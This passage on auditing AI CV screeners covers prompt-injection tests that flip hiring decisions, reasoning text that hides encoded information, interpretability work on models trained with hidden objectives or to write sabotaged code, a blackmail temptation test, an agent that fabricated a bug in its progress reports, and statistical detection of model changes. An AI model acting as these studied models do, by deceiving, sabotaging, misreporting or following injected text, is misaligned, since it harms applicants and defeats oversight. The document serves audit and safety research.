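Some failures escape both kinds of test. Davies and Bearman describe two. In one, a model needs its reasoning text to reach its answer, but the words don't describe the computation. In the other, the text carries information in its word choice or word order. Rewording the text while keeping its meaning can expose this hidden code, because the model then performs worse. Davies and Bearman conclude that no single test catches every failure, and they found no leading developer that publishes a full set. Tests of the text may also come too late.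 *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which measurements inside a model, taken before it wrote any reasoning, predicted its use of a cue as well as a monitor did after reading all the reasoning text.

### When decisions and justifications come apart

In *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb audited the reasons AI models gave for hiring decisions. Four models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, assessed synthetic CVs against the requirements of 14 jobs. Each model decided whether to shortlist or reject the applicant, judged whether the applicant met the requirements, and gave reasons. The researchers then repeated the assessment after adding text that pushed for the opposite decision, either in a recruiter's request or inside the CV.

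In 93 of 2,191 comparisons, the decision switched to the one the attacker wanted, and all 93 justifications had a new problem. In one example, the decision changed from reject to shortlist and the verdict on the requirements changed from "not met" to "met", with new explanations to match, although the applicant's qualifications were the same. In another, the decision changed from shortlist to reject, but the explanation supported shortlisting.

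The decision did not change in the remaining 2,098 comparisons, but 8 justifications (0.4%) had a new problem. An employer who checked only whether the attack had changed the decision would have missed them.

The 93 out of 93 result is not very surprising, because when a decision reverses and the qualifications don't change, the new justification will usually either misstate the CV or contradict the decision. The 0.4% figure is more informative, and shows that such problems were rare when the models resisted the attack. It covers only errors and contradictions, so a justification that moved from one true reason to another would not count. It also doesn't cover ordinary reruns without an attack. In the experiment on medical-device documents, the cited evidence often changed between such reruns while the label stayed the same.

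Roy and colleagues tested whether the justifications agreed with the CV, the rules and the decision. They state that their audit does not establish whether an explanation matches the model's internal computation. A justification could pass all their checks even if the model had reached its label in some other way and then produced a plausible text to fit it.

### Why asking again is not a check

An auditor who doubts the reason in a rejection letter might ask the model in a new session why it rejected the applicant. The model has no record of the earlier run, so it writes a plausible answer from her CV and the auditor's statement that it rejected her. If the auditor said instead that it had accepted her, it would probably write an equally fluent account of her strengths.

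The model's answer can confirm little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, when asked to justify rejecting this CV, the model cites the employment gap 60% of the time, limited experience 30% and the candidate's degree 10%. Two requests would then give the same reason only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). If the auditor submitted the CV from scratch and asked for a label with a reason, 55% of the runs would label her FIT and give reasons for accepting her. Only 27% (0.45 × 0.6) would both reject her and cite the gap.

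Even if the model gave the same reason every time, it might not have acted on that reason. It might cite the gap in every rejection because rejection letters often do, even if closing the gap would leave her chance of FIT at 0.55. Asking repeatedly measures how likely the model is to give a particular reason. To measure the effect of the gap, auditors have to run the model repeatedly on a version of her CV without it.

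Continuing the original conversation helps somewhat, because the new input then includes the earlier text and any reasoning the service has kept, which the model can quote. But software outside the model made the random draw that picked the label, so the conversation shows the label but not how easily it could have been different. If the model wrote no reasoning before the label, its explanation is still a new justification. Any reasoning text is worth logging during the original run, since later questions can't recover it.

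### What a model's reasons are good for

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the cue tests give too bleak a picture. The tests, they say, are designed to find failures that become rarer as models improve, and so miss what explanations do convey. They propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar cases.

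Researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, one of which asks whether an employee is likely to leave the company soon. Five other models saw a tested model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, with and without its explanation. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the predictors' errors. They also helped more than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. The conclusion held when the researchers used the models' reasoning text instead of the explanations written for users.

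Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Some of the other failures may be noise, because each model answered each case only once. No explanation could help anyone correctly predict the CV screener's next label for the constructed applicant more than 55% of the time.

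An auditor can learn about the model's general tendencies from an explanation that predicts well. If the screener cites employment gaps and does reject more applicants who have them, the explanation helps account for the 0.55, but not for the particular draw in which she was rejected.

A model's claims about what would change its decision are easier to test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) checked whether the input edits that models proposed flipped their predictions. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12 percentage point increase in the success rate. Young found no strong relationship between size and how often models mentioned cues, so a model that is good at predicting its own responses may still not mention what influenced it.

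Reasoning text is most informative when the model can't do the task without it. A conventional language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results, where a monitor can read them. Emmons and colleagues make this case in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). Davies and Bearman cite the example of OpenAI, which has said that its monitoring of reasoning text would probably have caught the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 if the monitoring had been running.

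Screening a CV is a weaker case, because a model can return FIT or NOT FIT without writing any reasoning. Fewer tasks may also need written reasoning as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Auditors can check some reasons without knowing how the model reached its label. If a justification quotes the CV, they can look for the quotation and judge whether it supports the claim. Such checks can find many errors. When Roy and colleagues removed the evidence for required qualifications from CVs, the detection rate in the models' item-by-item assessments ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Anyone with the CV and the assessment could have seen that the evidence was missing in the cases the models missed.

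An accurate quotation from a CV doesn't show that the quoted fact decided the case, and the same CV may contain facts that support either label. Checking quotations for errors is still useful, whatever produced the label. If the letter says the applicant lacks a licence that her CV lists, she can point to the line and ask the employer to correct the mistake.

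## What does access to the model's internals add?

Editing a CV and testing a model's stated reasons use only the model's inputs and outputs. An auditor with white-box access can also examine the computation in between. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each token. The activations at the last token determine the scores for FIT and NOT FIT. With the weights, an auditor can run the CV again and record all the activations, but they are useless as an explanation until someone works out what they represent.

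### Probes, features and interventions

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To find out whether the screener represents employment gaps, an auditor could run it on several hundred CVs with a gap and several hundred without, record the activations at one layer, and fit a weighted sum of them that separates the two groups. If the sum also separates new CVs, that layer carries information about gaps. The screener's labels may still not depend on that information. A probe also detects only features that the auditor thought to look for.

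A sparse autoencoder lets auditors look for concepts in a model without choosing them in advance. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that expresses the model's activations as a combination of features from a dictionary that may contain millions. It is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately while using few features at once. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. One feature might respond to career breaks and another to nursing licences.

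Neither tool shows what causes an output. To find out, researchers weaken or strengthen a feature while the model is running and see whether the output changes.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, combined features and interventions into a method for following a whole computation. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers. The training minimises

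Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

Here y_ℓ is the output of the MLP at layer ℓ, ŷ_ℓ is the transcoder's approximation of it, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes having many active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder produces a "replacement model", whose parts are easier to label.

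The researchers then draw an attribution graph for one prompt. Each node is an active feature, an input token or a possible output. Each arrow's strength is the source's activation times a fixed weight, A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t), and the strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. In an invented example, an "employment gap" feature with an activation of 2.0 and a weight of −0.3 contributes −0.6 to a "suitable candidate" feature. A "required licence" feature with an activation of 1.5 and a weight of 0.8 contributes +1.2, so the total input is 0.6.

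These sums match the original model exactly on the prompt, but only because the researchers add "error nodes" to supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce and copy the attention layers' behaviour from the original run without explaining it.

### From "Dallas" to "Austin"

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

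In the graph, the token "Dallas" activates a group of features associated with Texas, although the prompt doesn't mention Texas. The word "capital" activates a group that promotes naming a capital city. Both groups feed a third group that raises the score of the token "Austin". Arrows also run directly from the "Dallas" features to the "Austin" features, so a two-step route and a shortcut operate in parallel.

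The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about how Haiku works. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "name a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "name a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

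The last result is the most convincing. If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, replacing Texas with California would not have produced the capital of California.

### Success rate, error and labour

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the researchers present them as proof that certain mechanisms exist but don't claim they are typical.

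The failures occur partly because the replacement model is a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues measured an average reconstruction error of about 11.5% on an 18-layer research model and 21.7% on Haiku. On the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's for only half of the test prompts. That test excluded the easiest tokens, which the original predicted with at least 80% confidence, but a screener's decisions on borderline CVs would not be easy to predict either.

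The graph's arrows also show cause and effect imperfectly. When the researchers suppressed one feature and measured the change in another, the changes correlated with the graph's predictions at 0.72. The predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after an intervention but became much less accurate over many layers.

Because the method copies the attention layers without explaining them, some graphs leave out the decisive step. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with three options, and it correctly chose (B), 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Similarly, if a screener's instructions list the permitted labels, the graph may trace NOT FIT to the words "NOT FIT" in the instructions without showing why the model chose that label.

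Graphs take time to read, even after software has removed most of the nodes. An experienced reader usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, according to Lindsey and colleagues, and checking it with interventions can take longer. Anthropic estimated a few hours of effort for prompts of only tens of words. At one to two hours each, graphs for the 572 CVs in Ul Haq and colleagues' screening test would take 572 to 1,144 hours to read. At Anthropic's success rate of about a quarter, about 143 of them would be satisfying. Both estimates are probably too optimistic, because a CV has hundreds of words. Each graph also explains only one output token, so a screener that writes out its reasoning before the label would need many graphs for a single decision.

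Since 2025 the method has spread beyond Anthropic. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws the graphs for popular models with downloadable weights. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire AI, EleutherAI and Decode. An auditor could therefore try the method on a self-hosted screener without help from its developer.

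### Several circuits for one answer

A circuit is a group of connected features that produces a behaviour. Two careful auditors could find different circuits for the same label, because the circuit each one finds depends on how they trained the replacement model.

Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with a simpler design with a separate transcoder for each layer. They gave both the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". The simpler design produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer design merged them into features in the first layer. The merged version is easier to read, but the researchers acknowledge that it could hide a real process in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. In two graphs of a single prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer design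 and 3.7 with the simpler one.

The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features became more specialised as the dictionary grew. Researchers group similar features by hand to make the graph readable, and how to group them is another choice.

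The mathematics allows more than one description of the same activations. Suppose a layer had only two activations, and a CV gave them the values (1, 1). One dictionary might describe this as a "career break" feature at (1, 0) plus a "recent graduate" feature at (0, 1). Another might contain a single feature at (1, 1) for recent graduates with a career break. Both reproduce the activations exactly. A dictionary with more features than activations generally allows many such descriptions, and training with a sparsity penalty favors a short one. That a description is short doesn't mean the model computes that way.

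Interventions can rule out some circuits, but they can also make a feature look more important than it is. Researchers often push a feature to the opposite of its original value, or further, so the effect may be larger than anything the feature does in normal use. Suppressing a minor cause can also change a model's answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that its developers had trained to recommend chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best soup ingredient, it answered "Chocolate". Features linked to its hidden training objective contributed only weakly to that answer, and ordinary recipe features contributed more, yet suppressing the weaker group changed the answer to "vegetables".

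This matters most for near ties. The first applicant's scores for FIT and NOT FIT are 0.20 apart, so at temperature 0 her label flips if the auditor suppresses any feature that adds more than 0.20 to the gap. There may be a dozen such features, and an auditor who tested only one of them could wrongly report it as the reason she passed. How far each intervention moves the gap is a better measure than whether it flips the label.

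### The Jacobian lens

The most important development of 2026 is a cheaper way to read activations on current commercial models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which links patterns of activations to words in the model's vocabulary. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

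where h_ℓ stands for the activations at layer ℓ and h_final for those at the last layer. The derivative measures how much the final activations move, at the same token or a later one, when the earlier ones change slightly. The average covers many positions in a thousand texts. Multiplying a layer's activations by J_ℓ and applying the model's own final step produces a ranked list of words that the activations make more likely, either immediately or later in the text.

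In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens partway through the computation, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the technique on an open model.

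Gurnee and colleagues ran their main experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also tested whether the patterns the lens picks out matter more than the rest of the activations. These patterns accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance in a typical concept's representation. In one test, the model silently chose an item, such as a sport. Swapping the patterns for those of another item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the representation, scaled to the same strength, did so in 5%.

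However, the lens could miss a good deal in a CV screener. When Anthropic's researchers removed the patterns it detects, Claude could no longer do multi-step reasoning, but it classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Choosing between FIT and NOT FIT resembles those last two tasks, so the label may not depend on anything the lens can show.

In another of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared among the top words in the lens. It appeared only when the model was asked for the part of speech, though the model had evidently used the part of speech in both cases. Similarly, a screener could respond to an applicant's age without "age" or "old" appearing in the lens, so an auditor who found neither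 word could not rule out age bias. The basic lens also covers only single tokens, so it would need an extension to detect "employment gap".

### Looking for a hidden objective

White-box tools have succeeded most clearly at finding general tendencies. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One such bias, according to the model's training texts, was that reward models supposedly favour recipes with chocolate. The model also learned not to reveal its objective of exploiting these biases when asked.

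Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with the weights and the training data found it. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the objective.

The three successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, which contained texts describing the biases the model had learned to exploit. The fourth team had neither, so the experiment can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data, though the result is often read as evidence for white-box access. The experiment is also very small, with only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance it would be the fourth.

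Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model's internals. They found a feature that, in ordinary training texts, responded almost exclusively to discussions of reward-model biases. The feature was active on all 100 short questions and statements they tested when these were laid out as a conversation with an assistant. Without that format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem, which relates to one of the biases. This is strong evidence of a tendency built into the assistant's behaviour, and an auditor can get it without catching the model acting on that tendency.

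The 2026 work used the Jacobian lens on similar models. Gurnee and colleagues found the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit reward-model biases. In a model trained to write sabotaged code, Anthropic reports finding "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of answers to ordinary coding requests, and no such words in an unmodified model. But the researchers chose these models because they already knew what was wrong with them. An auditor without that knowledge would have to decide which of the many words in a readout deserve attention. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite probably miss a serious problem, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

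Researchers have also used the lens to expose a weakness in audits based on behaviour alone. In a test that tempts models to blackmail an executive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, but the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens as the model read the scenario. When researchers suppressed those patterns and related ones, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. An auditor who sends invented CVs to a screener should therefore consider whether the screener treats them differently from real ones, which the labels alone may not show.

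Searching for a tendency is easier than explaining one decision because the auditor can choose the evidence. A hidden objective that is active in every conversation leaves signs whichever prompt the auditor runs. The applicant's rejection happened only once, on one text, so the auditor has no such choice when explaining it.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Model diffing compares the internals of two versions of a model to find out what training changed. Suppose the CV's chance of FIT was 0.55 in March and 0.30 in April, and the provider had retrained the screener in between. An auditor with both sets of weights could run the same logged text through each version and look for features that became stronger or weaker. If an "employment gap" feature lowered the score for FIT more in April than in March, the auditor could suppress it in the April version and see whether the chance of FIT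 rose back toward 0.55.

Two versions of a model are hard to compare using separately trained dictionaries, because the features in one dictionary don't correspond to those in the other. Researchers can instead train a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both versions. The Jacobian lens avoids the problem because its patterns correspond to words, which are the same for both versions if they share a vocabulary.

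Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to compare Sonnet 4.5 before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In one example, a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller. The trained assistant's activations indicated danger while it was still reading the message. At the same point, the earlier version's readout consisted of words such as "pain" and "feels".

A second comparison is closer to what an auditor needs because it links an internal change to a change in behaviour. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted mid-task and asked for them. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug, and asked it for a progress report. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 (openly admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting it as real).

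The lens showed that words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more active. When the researchers removed 176 such patterns, the retrained model's score rose to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25. Almost all of the improvement on this test therefore depended on those patterns. A second test measured whether the model would follow a hidden instruction to deceive users. On this test, removing 63 patterns reversed only part of the improvement. The retrained model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.23, and the original's from 0.38 to 0.48.

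Model diffing has thus worked on commercial models, at least when the researchers knew the training's purpose. They had trained the model to write about ethics, so they could reasonably use a list of words about ethics and reflection to help select the 176 patterns. An auditor facing an unexplained update has no such list. A routine update might also move the gap between the two labels from 0.20 to −0.05 through small changes in thousands of features, none of which stands out.

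Many changes in a system's decisions between two days would involve no change to the model's weights. Anthropic's three faults in 2025 arose in the software around the model, and xAI said the Grok incidents involved prompts and other code. If a file comparison shows that the March and April weights are identical, the auditor has ruled out retraining and should look at the prompt, the serving software and the hardware. This check doesn't require interpreting any of the model's features.

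### What the weights can't show about a single run

The model's weights hold no record of past runs, so an auditor who wants an attribution graph of the applicant's rejection must get the original input text from another source. If the employer kept only the CV, and the job description that went with it has since changed, the graph will show a different computation from the one that led to the rejection.

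Even with the right text, an auditor can trace the model's internals only as far as the scores, because the software uses them to draw the label afterwards. In Lindsey and colleagues' work on the hidden-objective model, the model listed some top law schools and then added an irrelevant piece of advice. In 50 continuations of the same text at temperature 1, it urged the user to call the emergency services in 42% and to vote in 56%. In the graph, features for reward-model biases and for law jointly promoted both kinds of advice. When the researchers suppressed the bias features, the rates fell to 6% and 0%. They had found out why the model went off topic, but the graph could not determine which advice a particular user received.

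The same applies to the batch. An auditor who runs the second applicant's nearly tied CV alone on a private machine at temperature 0 may get FIT, even though the employer's busy server returned NOT FIT. The auditor can use the weights to show that a tiny disturbance would have been enough to change the result, but not whether one occurred.

Access to a model's internals can explain why a case was close. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' medical examples, Haiku had to choose one further symptom to ask about for a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. In the graph, pregnancy contributed most to the features for pre-eclampsia, followed by blood pressure, with the other findings well behind. Features for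 gallbladder and bile-duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Haiku's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile-duct disorder.

An auditor could examine the first applicant's CV in the same way. Suppose that, in the graph, her skills add 0.9 to FIT's margin over NOT FIT, her degree adds 0.3, her employment gap subtracts 0.7 and the error nodes subtract 0.3, which leaves the observed 0.20. From these invented figures, she would learn not only that the decision was close but also that her employment gap was the main thing counting against her. But closer cases require a more accurate replacement model. Here the unexplained part, the 0.3 from the error nodes, is larger than the margin, so the auditor could not say that the named features account for her being slightly ahead.

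The auditor doesn't need access to the model's internals to establish that the case was close. If the screener gives a label straight away, the log probabilities of the two labels are enough, and those require only grey-box access.

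## How can an auditor tell random variation from a changed system?

Suppose the screener labelled the applicant's CV FIT in March and NOT FIT in April. Two runs of an unchanged screener disagree 49.5% of the time, so an auditor can learn almost nothing from these two labels about whether the system changed. A system change is any lasting shift in the output distribution, whether from new weights, prompts, software or hardware. To detect one, the auditor has to collect many outputs from each period and test whether a single distribution could have produced both sets.

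The test can raise a false alarm, reporting a change when the distribution stayed the same, or it can miss a real change. The auditor sets the false-alarm rate in advance, often at 5%. The test's power is its chance of detecting a change of a given size. With a fixed number of runs, lowering the false-alarm rate also lowers the power, so an auditor who wants to improve both needs more runs.

### How many runs are enough?

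Suppose the applicant's chance of FIT rises from 0.55 to 0.75. The auditor runs her CV n times on one day before the change and n times on one day after it, and compares the two pass rates. The usual formula for n is:

n = [ z_a × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_b × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two chances of FIT and p̄ is their average. A 5% false-alarm rate gives z_a = 1.96, and 80% power gives z_b = 0.84. The auditor needs about 89 runs a day to detect a rise from 0.55 to 0.75, but about 1,530 to detect a rise from 0.55 to 0.60, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

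A large baseline reduces the number of runs needed each day. If the auditor has 1,000 runs from before the change, about 47 runs on a later day are enough to detect the rise to 75%. A small baseline can also distort every later comparison. With 89 runs, the measured pass rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so it could easily come out at 60% when the true rate is 55%.

A system may still vary even if an auditor finds no variation. Suppose an auditor runs 70 different CVs twice each and no label changes. If each pair has a chance c of disagreeing, the chance of seeing no disagreement in 70 independent pairs is (1 − c)^70, which falls to 5% when c is 4.2%. The upper limit on the true rate is then 4.2%, at one-sided 95% confidence. At that rate, an employer who screened 1,000 applicants twice would see about 42 labels change. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 pairs with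 no label changes.

All these figures assume independent runs. If the auditor sends 89 requests within a minute, they may all reach the same machine under the same load, and at temperature 0 the 89 results could be identical and no more informative than one.

At temperature 0, counting labels can also miss a change in the system. The applicant gets FIT on every run as long as FIT scores higher, so the gap between the scores could shrink from 0.20 to 0.01 without changing any labels. Researchers have therefore looked for outputs that give more information than a label.

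### Comparing whole answers

One option is to compare longer texts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from two sources, P and Q, and measure how similar the answers are within each source and between the two:

D = s(P, P) + s(Q, Q) − 2 × s(P, Q)

In the version that worked best, the similarity s of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token, averaged over pairs of answers. D estimates the maximum mean discrepancy between P and Q. If P and Q are the same distribution, answers from different sources are on average as similar as answers from the same source, so D is zero on average.

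The CV case is the simplest example, because each answer is one label and s is the chance that two labels match. If the chance of FIT is 0.55 in March and 0.75 in April, two March labels match 50.5% of the time, two April labels match 62.5% of the time, and a March label matches an April label 52.5% of the time. D is then 0.505 + 0.625 − 2 × 0.525 = 0.08.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on five models, using 25 prompts that asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage. With an average of ten 50-token answers per prompt, its median power was 77.4% against compressed or watermarked copies (watermarking puts a hidden statistical mark in a model's text). It had much less power against copies whose weights were stored at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision. The method could also use the Wikipedia answers to detect that a model had been trained further on computer code, so an update aimed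 at one task can be detectable in another.

In summer 2024, researchers compared 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models with the weights that Meta had published. They found that 11 endpoints gave a different distribution of answers, and each audit cost less than $1. That comparison requires a trusted copy of the model. If the weights are secret, the auditor has to use the service's earlier answers as the reference. The auditor can then detect a change, but not whether the service was right to begin with.

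Others have adapted the idea. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often an AI agent chooses each of its tools. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. The test then checks whether the service's tokens rank as expected among the local model's probabilities.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper way to make the comparison, using questions with few possible answers, such as picking a letter, number or colour from a list. The paper uses it to check relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. An audit asks each of five questions 50 times and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted service. For four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, an audit cost between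 $0.003 and $0.048 and reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time.

That success rate covers 15 swapped models for every unchanged one, so a test that caught every swap would still score 99.7% if it raised false alarms on 5% of unchanged models. Replacing one model with another is also a much larger change than a routine update.

### Log probabilities

A log probability reveals the chance behind a label directly. Log probability tracking, a method that Chauvin and colleagues developed, sends a service the letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. Because these numbers fluctuate between identical requests, the method compares averages. Its test statistic for N requests from each of two periods is:

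S = (1/m) × Σ_i | ā_i(1) − ā_i(2) |

Here m is the number of different tokens in the responses, and ā_i(1) and ā_i(2) are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods. If a response doesn't list a token, the method uses the lowest log probability in that response.

This is more sensitive than counting labels. When the probability of FIT rises from 0.55 to 0.60, as in the example again, its log probability rises from −0.598 to −0.511 and that of NOT FIT falls from −0.799 to −0.916, so S is about 0.10. Suppose each value fluctuates by about 0.01 between requests. An average of ten requests fluctuates by about 0.003, so the change is obvious after ten requests in each period, whereas counting labels would take 1,530 runs a day.

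A permutation test determines how large S would be by chance. The software pools the 2N responses, randomly splits them into two groups of N, recalculates S, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these random splits in which S is at least as large as in the real split. If the system hasn't changed, the real split is just one more random split, so a p-value below 0.05 comes up about 5% of the time. The test doesn't assume a particular distribution for the fluctuations, but it does assume that the responses are interchangeable when nothing has changed. Responses that drift with the time of day would violate that assumption.

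### Near ties as detectors

Most services don't return log probabilities. A second method from Chauvin and colleagues, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), needs only the output text. It uses prompts for which two different first tokens are almost equally likely.

The method exploits the extreme sensitivity of near ties at low temperatures. A small change d in the gap between two labels' scores changes the chance of FIT, P, by about P(1 − P) × d / T at temperature T. The result of a single run has a standard deviation of √(P(1 − P)). Dividing the change by this noise gives the signal in each run, √(P(1 − P)) × d / T. The number of runs needed to detect the change is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the square of that signal. For d = 0.01, the signal is:

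| Temperature | Exact tie | First applicant's CV (gap of 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |

At temperature 1, the tied prompt detects changes no better than the applicant's CV does. At 0.01, the tied prompt needs about 10,000 times fewer runs than at 1, while the CV is useless. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal vanishes if one token alone has the top score and grows without limit if two or more tokens share it, for almost every direction in which the weights could move.

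Once B3IT has found prompts that produce more than one first token in three tries, it runs each one 50 times at the lowest available temperature to build a reference. Each later check runs each prompt three more times. Even a slight change in the model tends to break the tie between the possible first tokens, so that the same one appears every time.

The simplest alarm rule compares the set of tokens in the new answers with the set in the reference. On one prompt, this rule raises too many false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, three answers all agree with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%, and the missing token triggers a false alarm. Watching five prompts and reacting to any mismatch would raise the false-alarm rate to 76% (1 − 0.75⁵).

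In their experiments, the researchers instead averaged over five prompts. For each prompt, they calculated the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each token. For an even tie, this distance is 0.5 if all three new answers agree and about 0.17 if they split two to one. If all five ties have broken, the average is 0.5. Without a change, the average reaches 0.5 only if each of the five prompts gives three identical answers, which has a probability of about 0.1% (0.25⁵).

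Real services don't fit this model perfectly. At temperature 0 the system makes no random draw, and its answers vary because of rounding and server load, so three requests sent together may agree more often than three coin tosses would. Chauvin and colleagues also noticed that many endpoints behave differently at exactly 0 than at very low temperatures.

### Accuracy and cost

To compare the methods, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange from small open models. They altered the models slightly by training them further, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. The table gives each method's AUC, the chance that it scores a comparison with an altered model higher than one with an unaltered model. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The costs are for a year of hourly sampling at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

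| Method | Output it needs | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra exam questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| B3IT (later benchmark) | Text | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Model equality testing at temperature 0 (later benchmark) | Text | 0.88 | $67 |

The last two rows come from a later version of the benchmark with more models and some even smaller changes, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in the first three. Log probability tracking scored higher than the exam questions, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance. Log probability tracking also costs about 2,400 times less. Its $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so a test that needs ten new responses takes ten hours to collect them.

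A high AUC does not guarantee a usable alarm, because AUC averages over every possible threshold, including those with false-alarm rates too high for an hourly test. The benchmark also used small models, with at most 9 billion parameters, and simulated the other users' traffic.

### Changes in commercial services

Chauvin and colleagues used log probability tracking to monitor 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, but it was 2.2 at Fireworks and 1.9 at Lambda. Two of the changes to free models also appeared on the paid versions of those models, so there may have been only 35 separate events.

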